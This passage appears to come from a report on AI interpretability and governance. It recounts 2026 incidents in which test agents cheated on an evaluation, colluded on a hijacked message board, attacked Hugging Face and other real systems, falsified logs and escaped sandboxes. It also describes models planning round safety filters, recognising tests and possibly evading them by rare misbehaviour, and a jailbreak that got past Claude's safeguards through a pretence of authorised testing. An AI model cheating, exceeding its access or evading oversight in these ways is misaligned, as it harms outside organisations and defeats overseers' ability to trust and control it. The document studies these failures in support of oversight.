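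Many of these agents had a task that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. They therefore looked for ways to fool it, and most went to Hugging Face hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on this check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting their answers.

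Other accounts of the motive differ somewhat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for the test's answers, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as searching for solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. The model judged that about 60 percent mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. So people could disagree about the agents' immediate aim even with their reasoning written out, though everyone agreed that they wanted to pass by cheating.

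The agents often noted that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, and concluded, "We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of these agents did so.

### Whether a reading would have stopped the attack

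OpenAI's later review of its training records gives the best reason to think that a reliable reading would have helped. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems that were off limits, and some had earned rewards for it. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to copy it and got full credit. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises an article in Fortune, describes a similar problem with the July test. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing grade whether it admitted this or was caught cheating, so it lost nothing by trying to cheat.

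If OpenAI's researchers had known about this tendency during training, they could have corrected it or refused to run the model with its safeguards off. They could have found it without looking inside the network, because the agents had written down what they were doing. OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, since the company expanded its monitoring after it knew what to look for. Before the attack, it used such monitoring mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research runs like this one.

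Staff had also received warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders following up an alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using a shared software service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

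Two weeks before the attack, responders had already connected the network traffic to the test and to the agents' messages. A clear finding that the model would attack outsiders might still have persuaded the staff to end the run, since responders can learn little from a traffic alert about what an agent will do next. But the finding would have helped only if it had reached someone able and willing to end the run.

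The finding would also have had to predict how the agents behaved as a group. There is no sign that any of them began the test with a plan to attack Hugging Face. The idea developed on the message board, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Even rare behaviour becomes likely with enough agents. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking for a way into another company's systems and sharing what it found, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 86 percent, and one may be enough to prompt others to join in. A scan that missed a tendency this rare in a single agent would therefore have missed a serious danger.

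Investigating the attack afterwards was also difficult. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so Wijk and colleagues could not question it. They had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read it for them. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and once did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

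About 7 percent of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. This supports the case for interpretability, because an agent that can alter a log of its actions would probably find it much harder to alter a recording of its internal activity. The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer but made little effort to deceive people or disguise their reasoning. Written reasoning would be a much less reliable guide to a model that was trying to deceive people.

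### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

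Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional one and reached several hundred rows of its data. It eventually recognised in every run that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason, and twice it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that everything around it was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model broke into one organisation's application, later worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

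Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no sign that a model was pursuing an aim of its own. The company has an interest in that conclusion and was discussing an independent review with METR. The conclusion fits the research model well, since that model stopped once it understood its situation, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, combines both explanations by classifying the case as a malfunction caused by misconfiguration.

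Scanning the research model for bad aims before the tests would probably have found little, because its error was a mistaken belief about where it was running. Live monitoring might have helped more. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 had already shown that researchers could influence whether a model recognised a test. If a probe could detect a model's suspicion that its surroundings were real, it could pause the run for a person to check, perhaps before Mythos 5 dismissed the idea. Nobody has shown that such a probe would have worked here. Checking whether the test machines could reach the internet would have been far simpler, and Anthropic lists this check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

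Spot checks of the records would probably have missed the problem. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of picking at least one of the six. For a 95 percent chance, they would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total. The earliest incidents were in April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything. Once the review began, Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day, notified its testing partner and the organisations three days later, and published its account on 30 July.

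### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an unreleased OpenAI model obtained non-public statistics from a portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI said that the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed personal health records. The company learnt of the access in August, while reviewing earlier training incidents, and notified the government on 10 September by email to a publicly available address.

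That was 12 weeks after the event. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon called this response "not good enough", and that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian government websites. He also agreed that Medicare's operator might never have discovered the access if OpenAI had not written to it.

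Officials' emails and text messages, cited in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that some of the delay was also on the Australian government's side.

Much less is known about this model's reasoning than about the reasoning of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It probably had the same tendency to go out of bounds when stuck, in which case reading the models reliably during training could have prevented both incidents. But opacity did not cause the delay in notifying Australia, because OpenAI already knew what its model had done. If the company had spotted the access in June and investigated it at once, it would have had another warning before its agents reached Hugging Face.

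### An espionage campaign that people ordered

In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign that used its Claude model to spy on companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made the main decisions. The group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as security staff running authorised tests.

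A scan of Claude's aims would probably have found that it was trying to help a legitimate client. The facts that made the work criminal were outside the model, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the persuasive email. Interpretability might still have helped if Claude had internally represented the requests as suspicious, or if researchers at Anthropic could have used it to learn why the pretence worked and train the weakness away. Even then, the operators could have tried another company's model or downloaded one without safeguards.

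Greater reliability might even have helped the attackers. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. If researchers used interpretability to correct that fault, both honest customers and spies would benefit.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations. It published a report about two months after first detecting the activity. The outcome therefore depended mostly on how closely the company monitored its customers.

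### The causes compared

In the table, F marks a finding by investigators, including companies that investigated themselves, and I marks an inference from what they found.

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model was trying to do | Pass a test by cheating, often on an unsolvable task (F) | Complete an exercise that it mostly took to be simulated (F) | Find answers for an evaluation (F), probably from the same habit of cheating when stuck (I) | Help people who claimed to be authorised testers (F) |
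| How its surroundings were set up | Safeguards off, unsolvable tasks, and a shared service that gave a way onto the internet (F) | Internet access that the instructions said did not exist (F) | Access to live websites, without monitoring that caught the problem in time (I) | An ordinary product whose safeguards the operators got past (F) |
| What people ordered | An attack on an assigned test target by one permitted route (F) | An attack on a fictional target, with no limits on where to look (F) | Nothing that was meant to involve entering non-public systems (F) | Espionage (F) |
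| How long disclosure took | 8 days from the last day of the attack to OpenAI's public statement (F) | At least three months after the earliest incidents, but 6 days after discovery (F) | 12 weeks before OpenAI told the government (F) | About two months from detection to publication (F) |
| Whether a reliable reading would have prevented it | Probably, if OpenAI had acted on it (I) | Perhaps in part, with live monitoring (I) | Possibly the access, but not the delay (I) | Probably not (I) |

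Most of the findings come from the company whose model was involved. OpenAI set limits even on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and colleagues were not to examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well the safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They believe the report omits nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that their concern not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their decisions about the text.

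### What the incident counts leave out

According to The Decoder, METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a sandbox or made up results. By October, Fortune had counted more than 100 cases of agents leaving their test environments and attacking outsiders, according to Financiarul. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents.

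These figures can't show what share of the harm from AI comes from human misuse. They count only cases in which agents did something that nobody wanted, so they would all leave out the GTG-1002 campaign. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by a large international group of experts, treats fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery made with AI as well-documented harms, but notes that there is still only limited systematic data on how common these forms of misuse are.

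A share calculated from public reports would also be misleading, because the two kinds of incident come to light differently. Fraud victims often know they have lost money, though they may not know AI played a part. A break-in by a test agent may stay hidden unless the developer searches its own records and discloses what it finds. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports on a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November 2026. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. If that is correct, at most about a third were public. No court has tested the claim, and the higher figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks.

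Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 80 cases of lost control and 80 of misuse, and the public heard about 27 of the first kind and 60 of the second. Misuse would make up 69 percent of the reported cases but only half of the real ones. Misuse could instead be the underreported kind, since nobody monitors what most people do with models they have downloaded. The total also depends on how hard companies look. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted it to search, so a rise in the count after July doesn't necessarily mean that agents were behaving worse.

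### Faulty aims or faulty precautions

On one reading of this record, the main problem was that companies ran capable models without knowing what they would do to succeed. OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security matter, but in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributes the attack to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. If one tendency learned in training caused many of the incidents, correcting it would have prevented more harm than repairing each test environment separately.

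The history of OpenAI's software service supports this. The company rebuilt it on 6 July and closed the routes that agents had used before, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through another flaw. The more capable a model is at finding such flaws, the less a developer can rely on containment and the more the model's aims matter. Anthropic's research model is further evidence that aims matter, though it is a single case. The faulty setup had already let it do harm, but it stopped when it identified its target as real.

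The other reading is that the companies already had much of the information they needed. OpenAI's agents described their plans in text that the company kept, staff saw warning signs in May and June, and on-call staff advised in late June that the test run did not have to stop. Anthropic and its partner did not check a network connection. OpenAI knew about the Medicare access before it told Australia, and the spies behind GTG-1002 got what they wanted from a model that was trying to be helpful. Better interpretability would have changed little unless the companies had also changed who monitored their tests and who had the authority to stop them.

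The second reading explains more about the Hugging Face attack because the written reasoning was so open. It will explain less if later models stop writing their reasoning down or learn to disguise it. Developers would then need evidence from inside the network just to know as much as OpenAI could have known in June.

Early detection does not guarantee a quick response. According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, according to the complaint, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

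## How companies and governments have acted on what they learned

Interpretability reduces risk only if it changes someone's decision. A company that finds something worrying inside a model can change how it trains the model, delay or limit the release, or just report the finding. Several of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe what its researchers found inside a model and what the company did next.

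### What changed after researchers looked inside

Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on alignment tests depended partly on recognising the tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* links this to several features, including one for "fake or suspicious content" that became more active on such tests as training went on. In one test, the model had to build a content filter and could improve its score by using 4.1 million user records marked as off limits. It normally refused to use them, but when researchers suppressed the feature, it used them and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

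Anthropic still released the model. No matter how the researchers suppressed its awareness of tests, it behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also noted that recognising a test need not involve deception, since it might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Because of the finding, Anthropic called for more realistic tests and recommended that white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, become a standard part of safety testing before release. It added that even understanding perfectly how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about how it behaves in real use.

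Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.5's internals mainly reassured the company. During training, an auditing program gave an early version of the model fake search results reporting that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model did not mention this to the user and gave a cheerful summary of the field. Anthropic examined the episode with a sparse autoencoder of about 3 million features. One active feature represented ignoring prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Anthropic concluded that the model had probably learned to disregard suspicious text too broadly, and did not find the episode particularly concerning. But features for holding back one's true thoughts and for fake explanations were also active, which is consistent with both Anthropic's explanation and a less innocent one.

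In 2026, internal findings led Anthropic to change how it trained Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic regularly sampled records of the model's work during training and flagged those in which features for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts were unusually active. An AI model sorted the flagged records into groups, and people read the most worrying ones.

In one task, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, which produced a valid solution. A feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying them. Someone who checked only the result would have seen nothing wrong, but rewarding the model in such cases could teach it to ignore restrictions in general. Anthropic corrected some of the training problems that this monitoring exposed. It never trained the model directly on the feature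 readings. Amodei had recommended this restraint to keep a scan useful as a test.

Other findings were harder to act on. Features for breaking rules made destructive actions more likely in some situations and less likely in others, where they seemed to make the model more cautious. A developer who turned such a feature down might therefore make the model worse. In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model planned a way round the filter, and features for evasion and secrecy became active. A second tool, which describes internal activity in words, indicated that the model was treating its plan as legitimate. Anthropic thinks both readings may be right, because a model can represent that it is getting around a check without representing this as wrong. Developers would still have to decide how serious it is for a model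 to get around a check in this way.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The internal findings did not determine this restriction, and researchers can establish that kind of ability without looking inside a model. Anthropic said its formal safety policy had not required the restriction. Because of concerns about alignment, Anthropic also held a 24-hour review before giving its staff wide access to an early version, which it had not done for any earlier model.

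When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It had discussed the change in an August risk report and attributed it to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in security tests.

### Pauses and a shelved model at OpenAI

OpenAI made larger sacrifices. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported that its largest planned training run also remained on hold. After another agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Later that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1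 Astra's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions show that a leading company will give up time and revenue because of evidence about alignment. In each case, though, the reported evidence was about what models had done. This fits Greenblatt's prediction that people will take strong action only when they can see misbehaviour for themselves. The pauses also followed break-ins or escapes, and OpenAI had let its tests continue after earlier warnings in May and June. By August it was also under public pressure, so the pauses do not show what it would have done with the same information in private.

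The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that tests can prevent harm, because it came before the public had access to the model. But shelving one version may not delay the next for long. Within weeks, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was looking ahead to version 6.2.

### A promise to pause and its removal

Anthropic once went further than OpenAI by saying in advance when it would stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, implied that it would pause development and deployment if it could not keep its models' risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. The same day, the company gave its staff access to the first early version of Mythos Preview.

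*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes the company's two main reasons for revising its safety policy. First, Anthropic expected that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not reached a higher level of capability, because declaring that it had would have triggered very costly precautions or even a pause.

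That second problem would also affect any rule based on interpretability. If a company may release a model only after a scan finds no problems, the company has a reason to choose a scan that finds little. Someone outside the company would have to choose the scan, or at least set a minimum standard for it.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company keeps its existing safeguards, but protection against theft of its models by foreign states is now only a recommendation. Every three to six months, it will publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff can use. It also publishes a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances, such as when the company has removed a significant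 amount of material from a report on a "highly capable" model.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. Its first policy already allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second widened this exception to cover a competitor about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an honest account of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. They also accept that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger, and that a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk but defends the release anyway will not have the same effect.

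An earlier dispute of this kind concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without all the detail it had promised about the fourth. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

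The February 2026 change matters most for models that speed up AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher there. Evidence from inside the model would be an obvious thing to include in such an argument. Version 3.0 replaces this threshold with a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Once a model reaches it, Anthropic promises to pursue the relevant goals on its list, and only recommends that the industry produce a "strong argument" for safety.

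Anthropic may reach the new threshold soon. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In November 2026 Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had warned, in an amended document for its share offering, that it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. A further revision of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), had been in force since July.

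### A release before the last check

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had similar evidence about the hacking abilities of two models but made different decisions about who could use them. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to the general public and relied on safeguards to make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-5.5 before its release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute rated it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and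 that its own outside testers confirmed the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. The institute could not properly run the tests needed to check this, and OpenAI released the model.

Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, accepts that the safeguards may work and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. He objects that the public has to trust the company on this, because no company has to wait for the institute's approval or follow its advice. Interpretability might have made the final check faster or more thorough, but only if the institute could have applied it to the version OpenAI was about to release.

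### What current rules require

The European Union has the most extensive law. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, compare 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and conclude that the evidence accepted under Article 55 consists of behavioural tests and documents. Article 92 goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate a model itself and request access through technical means, including source code. The Commission could use this power to have experts examine a model's internals, but it isn't required to.

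Article 14 of the Act sounds closer to interpretability. It requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to "correctly interpret" the systems' output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the article sets no standard for how accurate an explanation has to be. A coloured map of the words that most influenced an answer might satisfy it, even if the map revealed little about how the model reached the answer.

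In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required third-party safety assessments and a way to shut models down, and imposed civil penalties. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. Seth and Sankarapu say that it kept the claims about catastrophic risk but replaced the strongest means of checking them with disclosure and incident reports. SB 53 and the laws in New York and the EU built on company policies like Anthropic's. Anthropic now publishes a separate document to meet its legal duties, so it can change its voluntary policy without changing what it tells regulators.

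Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its written procedures without examining a model, so how much these audits reveal about a model's hidden aims will depend on what auditors must check and what access they get.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, also provides for outside checks. According to Gan, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and companies do not have to publish what the auditors find. The signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and they suggest that lawmakers might later turn the four steps into law. They could use the meetings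 to agree on a common internal scan, though agreeing on standards together risks breaking competition law.

The EU's Act, California's law and the accord do not require evidence from inside a model before its release. A company may use such evidence to support its claims, as Anthropic does, but it can also rely on tests and documents alone.

### Claims that behavioural tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu, of the AI company Lexsi Labs, see this as a serious weakness. In a May 2026 paper, they argue that governments increasingly ask for assurance that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control, but accept evidence that cannot establish this. They object to using behavioural tests to prove that something is absent, because a model that hides an aim during testing produces the same results as a model without one. They do not object to using such tests to measure bias or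 show that a model has some ability.

They rank access to a model on five levels: using it as a customer would, reading documents about it, partial access to its internals, full access to its internals, and access for government bodies. A law has what they call an audit gap when the evidence it requires assumes a higher level of access than independent evaluators normally get. They rate California's law as worse than the EU's Article 55. Evaluators could close the Article 55 gap with better arrangements for access, but the claims about catastrophic capabilities in California's law would require a kind of access that no evaluator regularly has.

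These ratings involve judgement. Statutes rarely state what level of access they assume, and Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of their 21 entries against the original legal text. A company can also comply with a law without proving the underlying claim to anyone. But the main argument does not depend on the ratings, and the earlier Bayes' rule calculation supports it.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview notes that a model could also avoid detection by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaved in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,800 conversations would have less than a 2 percent chance of including even one example, while 10 million conversations with customers would include about 100. To see whether models could do this, Anthropic told them to take a particular action 1 percent of the time. In 4,000 trials without help, Mythos Preview never took the action. When the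 instructions suggested a way of generating random choices, it took the action 18 times. For now, models seem to find it hard to evade tests this way unaided, so behavioural tests are somewhat more informative than they would otherwise be.

Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. One is that better behavioural tests are enough when a company combines them with a structured safety argument, as in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions in which an aircraft operates, whereas advanced AI has no comparable limits. Another objection is that evaluators mainly need more access. They reply that evaluators with more access to the same kind of test would still learn only about behaviour. A third is that it would be better to design safeguards that hold even if a model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu support this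 work but think it addresses a different question, because the safeguards limit risk only while they hold, and some laws concern the model itself.

The other two objections concern interpretability. The first is that it is too immature for regulation. Seth and Sankarapu partly agree, so they propose a voluntary trial. The second, which they take most seriously, is that regulators would replace one kind of weak assurance with another that only looks more scientific. A company might even train its model to produce a pattern that a probe detects but that has little to do with how the model behaves. To guard against this, they would require several kinds of internal evidence that would be hard to fake together.

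In their trial, a company might claim that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. Besides ordinary refusal rates, it would supply three results:

- a probe that detects from the model's internal activity whether a prompt calls for refusal
- an experiment showing that refusals fall sharply when researchers disable particular components
- a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training and was not there before

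An outside evaluator would reproduce each result inside secure hardware, with a fixed amount of computing power, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. An independent body would set the minimum standards in advance, because companies would otherwise choose an easy scan. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on a measure called AUROC. This means that, given a random pair of prompts, one that calls for refusal and one that does not, the probe would give the first a higher score at least 95 percent of the time.

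The trial covers only claims that an evaluator can check against a set of test cases, such as claims about refusals. This makes it a weaker fit for the argument than it first appears, because it would exclude claims like "This model has no hidden objectives", which Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests can't support. The trial could give regulators and companies useful practice with internal evidence, but success would not show that the method works for hidden objectives.

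Their evidence that internal tools can find hidden aims is also limited. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones, but to measure these rates, researchers needed examples they already knew to be deceptive. They also cite Anthropic's exercise with a planted aim, but the teams that succeeded could also search the training data.

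One condition Seth and Sankarapu give for changing their minds is that, within two or three years, trials show internal evidence to be no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones. The AuditBench results already partly support that finding, though the models there did not have to recognise tests in order to hide their flaws.

Model size also limits the trial. Its simpler parts are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but secure hardware cannot yet run all of it on the largest models. Comparing a model before and after safety training would also require an early version, which companies are reluctant to share. So governments need better interpretability to check the claims they ask for, and researchers need governments or companies to give outsiders enough access to test whether interpretability works. If it doesn't,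 Seth and Sankarapu think governments should ask companies for narrower claims.

### Embedded evaluators and Anthropic's share offering

One way to provide that access is to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside a company. Amodei called for this in a September 2026 essay that also urged the industry to slow development. Ten days later Anthropic released a new Opus model. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share-offering documents that it will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Embedded evaluators make restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing, but they would not by themselves give Anthropic a reason to stop.

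Anthropic filed those documents publicly on 26 October 2026, and they are unusually direct about the limits of its tests. Wang and Soni (2026), who saw a draft in September, quote the company's admission in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that models' possible awareness of tests places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that in about 29 percent of the main behavioural tests, analysis of the model's internals indicated that it was privately considering whether it was being tested.

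Anthropic also warns in the filing that new models could arrive faster than it can evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning, that the company may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it. Companies commonly list every risk they can think of in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. The admission about tests is more informative because the company's own research supports it.

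About 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. This is close to the 5 percent Gan assumes, though Gan's figure is a share of all computing power, including what serves customers. The New Republic puts Anthropic's agreements to buy computing power at $475 billion over the next decade, and the company can't cancel most of them. Anthropic could use that capacity to serve customers during a pause in training, but it would need enough customers to cover the cost, and it told investors that new models drive customer demand.

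Embedded evaluators might discover something outsiders would miss, but they would still have to persuade the people who run the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to protect the company's public mission, can elect most of the directors. But Mowshowitz reads the documents as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The founders also jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters.

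## What surveys and public statements show about expert opinion

Embedded evaluators would have to persuade people who already hold opinions about AI risk. Surveys and public statements give some idea of those opinions and of whether specialists expect better interpretability to remove the risks they fear.

### What AI researchers feared in 2023

In late 2023, AI Impacts ran what was then the largest survey of its kind. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 percent. One question described 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. These five worried the most people:

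| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes false information easy to spread, for example through deepfakes | 86% |
| AI is used to manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

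Respondents also rated a scenario in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals were not set correctly. Fewer of them thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern than said the same of any of the five scenarios in the table. All five could happen with models that do what their operators want, so most of these researchers saw serious problems that correcting a model's goals would not remove.

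The ranking doesn't show which scenario respondents thought would do the most harm. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, so a respondent could reasonably be very concerned about them and still think a misaligned system would be far worse if it ever appeared.

The survey's questions about extinction show how much wording can matter. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked another group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 percent. The second question covers only some of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so its probability can't be higher. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The respondents may still have been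 right to distinguish loss of control from other dangers, but these percentages are a poor basis for estimating how large the danger is.

The low response rate adds more uncertainty. If 73 percent of the 15 percent who responded are concerned about authoritarian control, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 11 to 96 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme. Grace and colleagues paid participants, which probably attracted some people without strong views about AI risk.

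Only about 20 percent of the survey's respondents thought it more likely than not that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. About 70 percent wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority, but the survey's definition of that research included policy work as well as interpretability. Someone who wanted better laws and expected little from interpretability could therefore have given the same answer as someone with high hopes for interpretability.

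AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, so it can't show how opinion changed after the break-ins of 2026 or Cammarata's essay.

### What safety researchers expected to go wrong

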